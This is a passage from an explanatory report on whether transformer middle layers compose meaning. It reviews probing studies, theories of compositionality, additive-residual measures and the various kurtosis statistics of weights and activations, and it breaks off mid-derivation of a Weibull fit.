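# Do the middle layers of transformers compose meaning? Weight statistics, representations and tests by depth

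## Transformer layers and the claim about the middle ones

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers, all with the same internal design. Nearly every large language model in use today is a transformer. Small transformers have about a dozen layers, while large ones have eighty or more. Nothing in the design gives layer 5 a different job from layer 50, so any division of work between layers comes from training and from each layer's place in the stack.

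In a common account of that division, early layers assemble words from fragments, middle layers combine words into larger meanings, and late layers use the result to predict the next word. The compositional account is the hypothesis that the middle layers are where a model combines the meanings of parts into the meanings of wholes. If it is right, there might be traces of it in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. One possible trace is in their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are.

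### One sentence on its way through the stack

A tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "The vet calmed the guide dog" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, while a rarer word such as "unflappable" is split into several. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point the vector for "dog" is the same as in any other sentence.

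From here on, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part takes the current stream as input, computes an output of the same size, and adds it to the stream.

Attention moves information between positions, using four weight matrices. At the position of "dog", the query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream vector into a query. At every position that "dog" has access to, the key matrix $W_K$ produces a key and the value matrix $W_V$ produces a value. The model compares the query with each key, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. The output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into the stream. For position $i$, with stream vectors $x$ and queries of length $d$:

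$$a_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

If the query from "dog" matches the key from "guide", attention adds a transformed copy of the vector for "guide" to the position of "dog". A layer runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words, each position can draw on the whole sentence.

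The feed-forward part works on each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a longer list of numbers (the neurons), a simple nonlinear function suppresses some of them, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length. Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate. Once attention has brought "guide" to the position of "dog", the feed-forward part can respond to the pair and add information that neither word had alone, perhaps that this animal works for a blind person.

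After the last layer the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector that reaches the unembedding in a model with $L$ layers is a plain sum:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a^{(\ell)}$ and $f^{(\ell)}$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $\ell$.

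Because each layer adds to the stream, a layer need not be a separate stage of processing, even though some operations must happen in order. The output of layer 3 stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, so layer 30 can use it directly. If each layer replaced its input, layer 20 would have access only to what layer 19 passed on, and it would be natural to think of the stack as an assembly line. In a transformer, a layer may make a large change or almost none, and part of a job can happen in layer 9 and the rest in layer 17, with unrelated work in between. Order still matters when one operation depends on another. For example, information from "guide" has to reach the position of "dog" before a feed-forward part there can act on the combination.

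Because all layers share one stream, a researcher can also use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding early to show which token would rank highest if the model stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, notes that early layers often yield surface-level or seemingly unrelated continuations and that later layers converge on the final answer. It also cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model uses in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token.

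Models have different numbers of layers, so comparing them requires relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) plots its results this way. In this report, "middle" means a relative depth from about one third to two thirds, and "late" means anything above that. For example, layer 22 of 40 (0.55) is a middle layer, and layer 8 of 12 (0.67) is on the border between middle and late. These cut-offs are a convention, and some published claims about "the middle" depend on where one draws them.

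### Four ways of looking at a layer

Weight statistics, of which kurtosis is one, summarise the numbers in a layer's matrices without running any text through the model.

Probing requires running the model on text. The researcher records a layer's activations (the vectors it produces for particular inputs) and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun.

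Geometric measures describe the shape of the activations as a cloud of points. Skean and colleagues use entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation, and curvature, which is high when the path through successive tokens' vectors turns sharply.

In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and record how the output changes. Ablation removes a component or a whole layer. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they carry information that matters for the output.

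A successful probe shows that information is present in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied 32 open-weight transformers and found that the syntactic features they extracted with probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. This is a serious problem for arguments that infer "layer 12 does X" from "a probe finds X in layer 12".

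Probe results are more convincing when other kinds of evidence support them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied detokenization, the joining of word pieces into a representation of the whole word. Interventions indicated that this happens mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. If so, the stream at that depth should already differ between words the model will join successfully and words it won't, and a simple probe could tell them apart, both on their own and inside sentences. The early part of the common account therefore has fairly direct support, but the middle part has a more complicated history.

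### Where the early, middle and late picture came from

The usual citation is Tenney, Das and Pavlick's *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They froze BERT's weights and trained probes on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to be in those vectors already.

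"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" measured depth in two ways. In the first, a probe learned a weighted mixture of all layers for each task, and the average layer number under those weights was the task's centre of gravity. In the second, the probe received one more layer at a time, and the paper recorded how much each addition raised the score. On the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the same broad order from lower to higher layers: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was roughly the same in the 12-layer version, at similar relative depths.

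Other results in the paper fit its later reputation less well. Syntactic information tended to concentrate in a few layers, but semantic information was spread across nearly the whole network, and for two of the semantic tasks the mixing weights were close to uniform. The largest gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that shallow cues can resolve. Individual sentences also did not always follow the average order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, and switched to a sports team only after identifying it as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues described the work as exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

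In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, one of the founding papers for this view of transformer layers, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) described three tiers, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They found phrase-level information in the lower layers.

The version now in circulation places syntax and semantics a step earlier in the network. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, summarises it as syntax early, semantics beginning in the middle and broad integration late. He says this description is pervasive but the evidence for it is limited, because most layer-by-layer studies used older models, often BERT. A rival four-stage account, based on experiments that delete and swap layers, has not replaced it.

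Papers from 2026 still use this view of the middle layers to interpret results that do not test it. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of a picture-naming model that contains a 40-layer language model. They then compared the pictures it got wrong with those that 88 people with aphasia got wrong. For correct naming, the match was closest when the noise was in layer 22 (0.55). They call layer 22 a "semantic processing layer", citing probing work from 2019 and 2020. But in their data the match for semantic errors peaks at layer 35 (0.88), well into the late layers.

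Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for the depth at which a model's activations best separate right answers from wrong ones. The best depths in five models were 0.60 to 0.70, which they interpreted as a transition from syntactic to semantic encoding. But they tested no depths shallower than 0.60, so the comparison cannot show what changed before that point. One of the five models did best at 0.60, the edge of the tested range.

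The reasoning is completely circular in a weaker paper, *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026). Ghosh, Datta and colleagues chose layer 8 of the 12-layer BERT because the 2019 hierarchy marks it as a transition from structure to meaning, measured the length of each token's vector there, and reported that the results confirm its role. In their sentence about the prime minister of Canada, "of" scores 21.38 and "Canada" 21.40. In their one comparison with layer 9, every token except the question mark has a longer vector at layer 8. Since those tokens include function words, this is poor evidence that layer 8 favours meaning.

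The idea that layers progress from grammar to meaning also appears in software. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool in which one AI model explains the internals of another and then checks its own explanations. In a published example, the checker marks a statement about early layers as verified because it matches a "well-established general principle". The features in that example don't fit such a progression, since one for country capitals is at layer 4 and several for article structures are at layer 21.

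When researchers do test this picture, the results partly support it. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax followed by semantics as the emerging consensus and confirms it only partially. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selects, for each token, the layer whose state matters most for predicting the next one, and finds a much weaker fit with the conventional layer roles than expected. Features for token-level and syntactic patterns, which the conventional view places in shallow layers, drew 40.1% of their selections from the deepest band (layers 9 to 11) and 25.5% from the shallowest (layers 3 to 5). The paper notes that the conventional view could still hold as a statement about averages.

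Bogdan's own probes give the most detailed check. In a 28-layer Llama model, features of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7 (0.07 to 0.25 of the model's depth), relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12 (0.29 to 0.43), and four-word analogies in layers 10 to 15 (0.36 to 0.54). More complex meanings therefore seem to appear in later layers of this model. In an 80-layer Llama model, though, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33, with a dip between, which a single composing stage in the middle would not produce.

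### Three claims inside the compositional account

The compositional account combines claims about what a transformer does, where it does it and how it learns to do it, and people tend to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

The operation claim is that the model builds representations of wholes out of representations of their parts. It would be false if the model had stored "guide dog" as a unit during training and retrieved it when the two words appeared, or if its good predictions came from loose associations between words. Whether the claim holds depends largely on what counts as composing.

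The location claim is that this building happens mostly in the middle layers. It could be false even if the operation claim is true, because a model might do its combining early or gradually across the whole stack. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take the early option seriously. When the researchers damaged layers at different depths, several semantic symptoms, such as unclear meaning and substitutions of related words, were concentrated in the first half of the stack, and three syntactic symptoms peaked at the very bottom. This doesn't show that composition happens in the early layers, since damage can disturb a process that finishes elsewhere, but it fits poorly with the idea that meaning starts in the middle.

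The learning claim is that training gives middle layers a different kind of structure from late ones. This could be true even if no layer composes meaning, since late layers might differ only because their outputs have to suit the unembedding matrix. Middle layers could also compose meaning without the claim being true, because what a layer does depends on its input as well as its weights. Two layers with statistically similar matrices will do different things if one receives word pieces and the other receives whole words.

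Weight statistics bear directly on the learning claim alone. An argument from kurtosis to composition has to supply the other two from somewhere else.

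## What it means to compose meaning

Researchers use "composition" for at least three things: building the meaning of a phrase out of its words (semantic composition), using the result of one inference in the next (multi-step computation), and handling new combinations of familiar material (compositional generalisation). A model could do one of these in its early layers and another in its late layers, or do one and fail at the others, so an experiment on one is not necessarily evidence about the rest.

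### The compositionality principle

According to the principle of compositionality, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), what the parts of an expression mean, together with its structure, fixes what the whole expression means. In an easy case like "red apple", if "red" means the set of red things and "apple" means the set of apples, the phrase means the set of things in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) treats "walk and sing" the same way, as the intersection of the set of walkers and the set of singers, which explains why anyone who walks and sings also walks. The principle has to include structure because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same words with the same meanings but describe different events.

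The logician Richard Montague (1970), in *Universal grammar*, gave the principle a mathematical form. In modern notation, for every grammatical rule $F$ that builds an expression from parts $e_1, \dots, e_k$, there must be an operation $G$ on meanings such that

$$m(F(e_1, \dots, e_k)) = G(m(e_1), \dots, m(e_k))$$

where $m$ gives the meaning of an expression. For "red apple", $F$ puts an adjective before a noun and $G$ takes the overlap of two sets. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism. In Montague's system, once someone has fixed the meanings of the basic words and one operation per rule, there is exactly one way to assign meanings to everything else. The equation puts no limit on how complicated $G$ may be.

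"Fake gun" needs a more complicated $G$ than "red apple" does, because a fake gun isn't in the set of guns. In a museum where all the guns are antiques and all the antiques are guns, the two nouns pick out the same set of objects. But a reproduction vase in the gift shop is a fake antique and not a fake gun, so "fake" must act on something richer than that set. Formal semanticists use intensions, which specify what a word picks out in every possible situation, not just the actual one. With intensions as inputs, "fake gun" can satisfy the principle.

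"Kick the bucket", in the sense of dying, is harder to accommodate. One defence is to count the idiom as a single vocabulary item that contains spaces. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* allows this for frozen expressions such as "a lot of", because the principle of compositionality doesn't specify what counts as a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defence is circular unless something other than meaning singles out idioms, of which English has about 25,000 by one estimate. The phrase can also be literal, which is a further problem for a language model. The model should compose the meaning of "kicked the bucket" from its words in a story about a farmer tripping in a milking shed, but retrieve a stored meaning in an obituary.

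People often name the principle after the logician Gottlob Frege because of a letter from about 1914, in which he explained that we can understand new sentences because we can construct their sense from parts. In *Frege, contextuality and compositionality*, Janssen points out that Frege never sent this version of the letter. Janssen argues that Frege instead held that we should never ask for the meaning of a word outside a sentence, and that he came at most to accept a weak principle, that the meaning of a sentence is a function of the meanings its parts have within that sentence. Janssen notes that this weak principle is trivially true, because one part could already mean what the whole sentence means while the rest add nothing.

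This triviality matters for transformers because, after a few layers, the vector at "apple" may hold information from everything earlier in the sentence. Showing that the sentence's representation is a function of such vectors then tells us very little about how the model built it. The vectors for the parts must come from a source that doesn't already contain information from the whole sentence, such as the same words processed on their own.

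The Stanford entry on compositionality describes Janssen's 1983 proof that almost any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by replacing the grammatical rules. Zadrozny showed in 1994 that replacing the meanings with new ones, from which the old can be recovered, has the same effect. The principle of compositionality is therefore a substantive claim only if the grammar and the meanings are fixed on independent grounds. Likewise, a researcher who may choose any vectors as the parts, any vector as the whole and any function between them will always find composition in a model.

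People can understand sentences they have never met, and someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake" too. These abilities are the usual evidence that people compose meanings, but they don't strictly require composition. In chess notation, "Nb5" means that a knight moves to the square b5, without specifying which knight. A reader who has followed the game from the start can work that out, even in a game nobody has played before, although on a natural reading the symbols in "Nb5" don't determine the move. Language models may likewise handle new sentences without composing their meanings, so good performance can't settle whether they compose.

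The principle is also about a language, while the compositional account is about a process inside a network. Three conditions seem necessary for that process to count as composition. The model must compute a state that carries the meaning of "red apple". It must compute this state from the states for "red" and "apple" and the relation between the two words. And it must use the same procedure for other phrases of the same form, such as "green apple" and "red door". A model that stored "red apple" as a whole could meet the first condition, but not the other two.

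### Chained inferences and new combinations

In multi-step computation, the result of one operation becomes the input to the next. To name the capital of the country where the Louvre stands, a model can go from the Louvre to France and then from France to Paris. Mathematicians call this chain of lookups, $g(f(x))$, the composition of two functions, and the shared name causes some of the confusion with semantic composition. Semantic composition merges two or more meanings into one, but "France" isn't the meaning of any phrase built from "Louvre" and "capital".

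The two overlap. Answering a question requires understanding it first, and understanding a nested phrase such as "guide dog trainer" might take two steps, starting with "guide dog". A correct answer is also weak evidence for either. The Louvre is in Paris, so a model could output "Paris" from that association alone, without identifying France.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, define compositional generalisation as the capacity to combine familiar words and syntactic structures in ways not seen in training. In COGS, one of their tests, a model translates sentences into logical formulas that state, for example, who ate and what they ate. Some test sentences require lexical generalisation, which means handling a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject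 in training and then as an object in the test. Others require structural generalisation because their arrangement is new, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than in any training sentence.

Whether a model passes such a test depends on its training data as well as its computation. If "hedgehog" had appeared as an object in training, the same computation on the same sentence would no longer count as generalisation. It can be very hard to show that a combination is new to a model trained on much of the public web.

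### What is not yet composition

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, merge vectors inside a model at two levels, word pieces into words and words into phrases. Their example of a word split into pieces is "mammal", which becomes "m", "amm" and "al". The pieces "m" and "amm" have no meanings, so there is nothing for $G$ to operate on. The model has to recognise the sequence and retrieve its meaning, much as it would with an idiom. Some pieces do carry meaning. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", joining them is composition on a small scale. In general, only the phrase-level merging is relevant to semantic composition, so the detokenization that researchers have found in early layers is not evidence that phrases are composed there.

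Adding context to a word is harder to separate from composition, because attention does both. When "river" comes before "bank", attention can shift the vector at "bank" towards the waterside sense. This changes the representation of a part, whether or not the model also represents a whole. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language can't depend directly on the earlier conversation or the speaker's intentions. In a standard puzzle, someone has painted a brown leaf green, and "This leaf is green" seems true to a person sorting decorations but false to a botanist identifying the tree. One solution is that the meaning of "green" shifts with the situation, so context adjusts a part and composition then proceeds as usual.

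Since a transformer has one vector per token and no separate place for phrases, the meaning of "guide dog" must be stored at the position of "dog" or spread over both words. In "The guide calmed the dog", "dog" also has "guide" in its context, but there is no guide dog. If the vector at "dog" shifts in the same way in both cases, the shift reflects only the presence of a nearby word. If the vector carries information about working animals only in the phrase, that is better evidence of composition. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, note that token representations become gradually more contextual through the layers. This alone would not show composition.

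Representing abstract categories is also different from composing meaning. A model may represent apples and pears as fruit, or "dog" and "idea" as nouns, without combining any parts, because a single word can belong to a category. Categories are more general than their members, whereas composition often produces a more specific meaning, as when "red" is added to "apple". In one task used by Aljaafari and colleagues, the model must give a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat", which tests category knowledge more than composition. In another, it must give the word that fits a definition, which requires combining the words of the definition.

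A model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe that receives the vectors for both "red" and "apple" can also learn to combine them itself, so it may succeed at a layer where the model has not combined them.

### Measuring composition by adding vectors

A common way to turn these definitions into a number is to predict a phrase's vector by adding the vectors of its words, and to see how far off the prediction is. Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors of two words on their own and $p$ the vector of the phrase. The relative additive residual is

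$$r = \frac{\lVert p - (\alpha u + \beta v) \rVert}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the researcher estimates once from many phrases and then keeps fixed.

Suppose the word vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and both weights are 0.8, so the prediction is $(0.8, 0.8)$. A phrase at $(0.9, 0.7)$ differs from the prediction by $(0.1, -0.1)$, which has a length of about 0.14. The phrase's own vector has a length of about 1.14, so $r$ is about 0.12. An idiom at $(0.2, -0.9)$ differs from the prediction by $(-0.6, -1.7)$, which has a length of about 1.80. The idiom's own vector has a length of about 0.92, so $r$ is about 1.96. A prediction of $(0, 0)$ would give an $r$ of 1, so the weighted sum is a worse prediction for the idiom than $(0, 0)$.

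The weights have to stay the same for every phrase. If they could change, $r$ would always be zero in this example, because $0.9u + 0.7v$ fits the ordinary phrase perfectly and $0.2u - 0.9v$ fits the idiom perfectly. This illustrates on a small scale the mathematical results about the principle, which show that anything can look compositional given enough freedom.

Even with fixed weights, a small residual doesn't prove composition. If we add the word vectors in "dog bites man" with equal weights, we get exactly the same total as for "man bites dog". This representation is perfectly additive, with a residual of zero, but it doesn't record who bit whom. Addition can distinguish word order if the weights differ. For example, a weight of 0.9 for a modifier and 0.5 for a main noun would give "law school" and "school law" different vectors. But a low residual doesn't show that a model makes any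 such distinction. Miletić and Schulte im Walde cite work in which vector addition rebuilt phrase vectors almost exactly, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.92 for BERT and above 0.99 for two related models. They also cite a study in which phrase similarities from models correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 overall, but only about 0.2 for pairs with reversed words, such as "law school" and "school law".

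The measure has another defect when used to compare layers. Researchers often represent a phrase by averaging the vectors at its tokens. In the embedding matrix, before the first layer, that average is an exact weighted sum of the word vectors, so the residual is zero. The score is therefore best when the model has composed nothing, because no word has yet received information from another, and it can get worse as the words begin to interact.

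A large residual does not rule out composition either, because $G$ need not be addition with one set of weights. Suppose the vector $(0.2, -0.9)$ belongs to "fake gun" instead of an idiom, with $u$ for "fake" and $v$ for "gun". A rule for "fake" that keeps a little of the modifier and subtracts most of the noun produces this vector exactly. If the same rule also fits "fake passport" and "fake beard", the model handles such phrases systematically, even though the usual weights give $r = 1.96$. "Kick the bucket" has no similar set of related phrases, since "kick the pail" has nothing to do with dying. The residual is the same for "fake gun" and the idiom, so they can be distinguished only by comparing related phrases. Information in the phrase vector that is unrelated to the phrase's meaning, such as information about the next token in late layers, can also raise the residual.

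### What each sense implies about depth

The definition of semantic composition only weakly constrains where in the stack it happens, and it doesn't favour the middle layers. Attention has to bring the parts together, and any word split into several tokens probably has to be joined first. After that a single layer could be enough, so a 40-layer model might compose "red apple" in layer 2, a relative depth of 0.05. If a model merges one level of a phrase at a time, "guide dog" should be ready before "guide dog trainer", and more deeply nested phrases should be finished later. But one layer can draw on several words at once, so this order isn't guaranteed.

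We can predict order more firmly for multi-step computation. If a model reaches Paris by way of France in a single pass, information about France must be available before the operation that uses it to find Paris. The two steps could still happen in neighbouring layers near the bottom or the top. Compositional generalisation gives us no basis for predicting location. It may depend on how many layers a model has in total, and Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generalised better at equal size, but a test score for the whole model doesn't show which layers did the combining.

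The claim that "middle layers integrate compositional meaning" requires those layers to carry out the process of semantic composition. To support it, researchers would have to show that representations of whole phrases first form in the middle layers, that the model computes them from the words and their arrangement, and that later layers use them. The word "integrate" makes the claim easy to defend with weaker evidence, because it can also describe adding context to words or passing an intermediate answer from one layer to another. A model could do both mainly in its middle layers even if it composes phrases much earlier.

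## What kurtosis measures in a weight matrix

Very different changes to a weight matrix can raise its kurtosis by similar amounts, so any argument that uses kurtosis as evidence about composition depends on what raised it.

### The formula and three ways to raise the score

For $n$ weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{w_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

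A weight one standard deviation from the mean contributes 1 to the sum, and a weight five standard deviations away contributes 625, so rare large values strongly affect the result. Subtracting 3 gives the Gaussian distribution a score of 0. The logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has somewhat heavier tails, scores 1.2. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, scores 3. Many papers don't subtract 3, so a Gaussian scores 3 in their results.

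*The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* explains why kurtosis is not strictly a measure of how peaked a distribution is, although people often describe it that way. Kurtosis falls when values move from the centre and the tails to the shoulders, which lie about one standard deviation from the mean. A uniform distribution scores −1.2. The lowest possible score is −2, which occurs when half the values equal one number and half equal another.

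Many transformers start training with Gaussian random weights, so each matrix begins with an excess kurtosis very close to 0. In a matrix of a million weights, the kurtosis varies by about 0.005 by chance. Suppose such a matrix has a standard deviation of 1, and we change it in one of three ways.

If we set one of the million weights to 50, it adds $50^4 = 6{,}250{,}000$ to a sum of fourth powers that was about 3,000,000. The average fourth power rises from 3 to 9.25, while the variance rises only from 1 to 1.0025. The excess kurtosis therefore rises from about 0 to $9.25/1.0025^2 - 3$, or about 6.2.

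If we instead give a tenth of the weights three times the standard deviation of the rest, the variance becomes $0.9 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$ and the average fourth power becomes $3(0.9 + 0.1 \times 81) = 27$. The excess kurtosis is $27/1.8^2 - 3$, or about 5.3.

We can also raise excess kurtosis without making any weight larger. If half the weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance falls to 0.505 and the average fourth power to 1.50, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.9. The unchanged half are now larger relative to the matrix's overall standard deviation.

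The last two matrices are mixtures of Gaussian groups with different spreads. For any such mixture with a mean of zero,

$$\kappa = 3\left(\frac{\langle s^4\rangle}{\langle s^2\rangle^2} - 1\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the group a weight belongs to and the angle brackets mean an average over all weights. The result is positive whenever the spreads differ, even though every group is perfectly Gaussian.

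The size of a matrix changes how much a single outlier raises its kurtosis, but not how much a mixture does. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a single weight 50 standard deviations from the mean would raise the excess kurtosis by only about 0.4. Comparing kurtosis between models of different widths is therefore risky.

### Four statistics that people run together

In papers on transformers, "heavy tails" and "kurtosis" may refer to any of four statistics. These summarise different numbers, and only two depend on the basis, the set of axes the model uses for the vectors in its residual stream.

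| Statistic | Numbers it summarises | What raises it | Does rotating the stream's basis change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise kurtosis | All the entries of a weight matrix | Outlier weights, or groups of weights with unequal spreads | Yes |
| Activation kurtosis | The coordinates of the vectors a model produces when it runs on text | A few coordinates with very large values | Yes |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | One neuron's scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary | A strong effect on a small set of tokens | No |
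| Tail of the weight spectrum | The singular values of a weight matrix | A few directions that the matrix stretches far more than the others | No |

Rotating the basis means describing every residual stream vector with a new set of perpendicular axes and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. The model then computes the same outputs with different weights.

### Kurtosis and the choice of axes

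The best-known work on this link, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), examines whether the individual axes of the residual stream have any special role. If they don't, each feature the model represents should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, and so do the coordinates of a sum of such directions. The excess kurtosis across a vector's coordinates should therefore be about 0.

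They calculated this for the stream vector at each token in a model with 200 million parameters and averaged over tokens. The values were far above 0, but dropped to almost exactly 0 after they applied one random rotation to the same vectors. A high activation kurtosis is thus evidence that the model's axes are special in some way. A value of 0 doesn't rule this out, because features whose strengths follow a Gaussian would also produce it.

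Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. Replacing the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike didn't remove them. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the excess kurtosis in their streams was almost exactly 0. In the basis in which the layers did their computing, heavy tails still appeared when every layer used the same rotation, but the tails were small when each layer had its own. Elhage and colleagues suspected, but said they had not proved, that the cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the stored axes differently from other directions.

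Other work also ties activation kurtosis to training choices. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) replaced the normalisation layers in a 1.2-billion-parameter model with other ways of keeping training stable. The paper's measure of activation kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower than in the standard model, although the two models predicted text equally well, both with a perplexity of 13.9.

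He et al. use a different measure from Elhage et al. They first calculate each coordinate's root-mean-square size over many inputs, then divide the mean fourth power of these sizes by the square of their mean square. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and can reach the number of coordinates in the stream when one dominates. Subtracting 3 would not turn it into an excess kurtosis. If every token had one huge coordinate, but a different one each time, the per-token measure used by Elhage et al. would be high, while the measure used by He et al. would be close to 1.

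Element-wise kurtosis in the weights depends on the axes too. Suppose the million weights with one outlier of 50 form 1,000 neurons with 1,000 incoming weights each. A random rotation of the stream's basis spreads the outlier over all the incoming weights of its neuron. Those weights now have a variance of about 3.5 instead of 1, and none of them stands out. The excess kurtosis of the matrix falls from 6.2 to about 0.02, although the model still computes the same function.

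For the matrix with half its weights shrunk, the effect of rotation depends on where the small weights are. If they are scattered at random, rotation evens them out and the excess kurtosis falls to nearly 0. If they are all the incoming weights of half the neurons, the excess kurtosis stays at 2.9, because rotation can't change the length of a neuron's weight vector. Even this remaining kurtosis is not fully determined by what the model computes, because in many designs one can halve a neuron's incoming weights in one matrix and double its outgoing weights in another without changing any output.

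### Vocabulary kurtosis and the weight spectrum

Vocabulary kurtosis describes a single neuron. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiply a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the unembedding matrix $U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, $z = wU$. Vocabulary kurtosis is the excess kurtosis of these scores. For a neuron's outgoing weights, the highest scores belong to the tokens the neuron promotes most directly.

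Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a neuron gives 50 of them a score of 10, while the other scores follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The vocabulary kurtosis is about 4.3, whether the 50 tokens are all names of animals or have nothing in common.

Rotating the stream's basis changes $w$ and $U$ together, so the scores stay the same. Avrahamy and colleagues rotate $w$ while keeping $U$ fixed, which changes the scores, to search for directions close to $w$ with higher kurtosis. They mask "glitch tokens", which the model has barely trained on and whose vectors can be extremely long, because the search would otherwise tend to settle on them. Unequal vector lengths can also give a random direction an excess kurtosis above 0, since its scores are then a mixture of distributions with different spreads.

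*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) computes an earlier version of the statistic from the cosines between a neuron's outgoing weights and each token's vector, which removes the effect of vector length. But its main comparison ranks each neuron against others in the same layer, so it can't show whether kurtosis is higher in one layer than in another.

The weight spectrum describes a matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Researchers usually study the squares of these values, which are the eigenvalues $u$ of $W^{\top}W$, and fit a power law to the largest ones. Above some cut-off, the density of eigenvalues is roughly proportional to $u^{-\alpha}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

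The identity matrix is an extreme example of how far element-wise kurtosis can differ from the tail of the singular value spectrum. A 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All its singular values equal 1, so its spectrum has no tail, but its element-wise excess kurtosis is about 995. Multiplying it by a random rotation makes its entries nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis near 0, and leaves every singular value at 1.

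Conversely, a weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even when its individual entries aren't heavy-tailed. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) model such matrices mathematically and note that they also occur in trained networks. They cite earlier work in which the heaviness of the spectral tail predicted model performance, but those results are not evidence about element-wise kurtosis.

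### A statistic that ignores the outliers

Since one weight can dominate the kurtosis of a whole matrix, some researchers prefer a measure that leaves out the extremes. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, ignores the signs of the weights and fits a Weibull distribution to their magnitudes. In this distribution, the share of magnitudes below $x$ is

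$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-(x/\lambda)^k}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. Rearranging and taking logarithms twice gives

$$\ln\bigl(-\ln(1-F)\bigr) = k\ln x - k\ln\lambda$$

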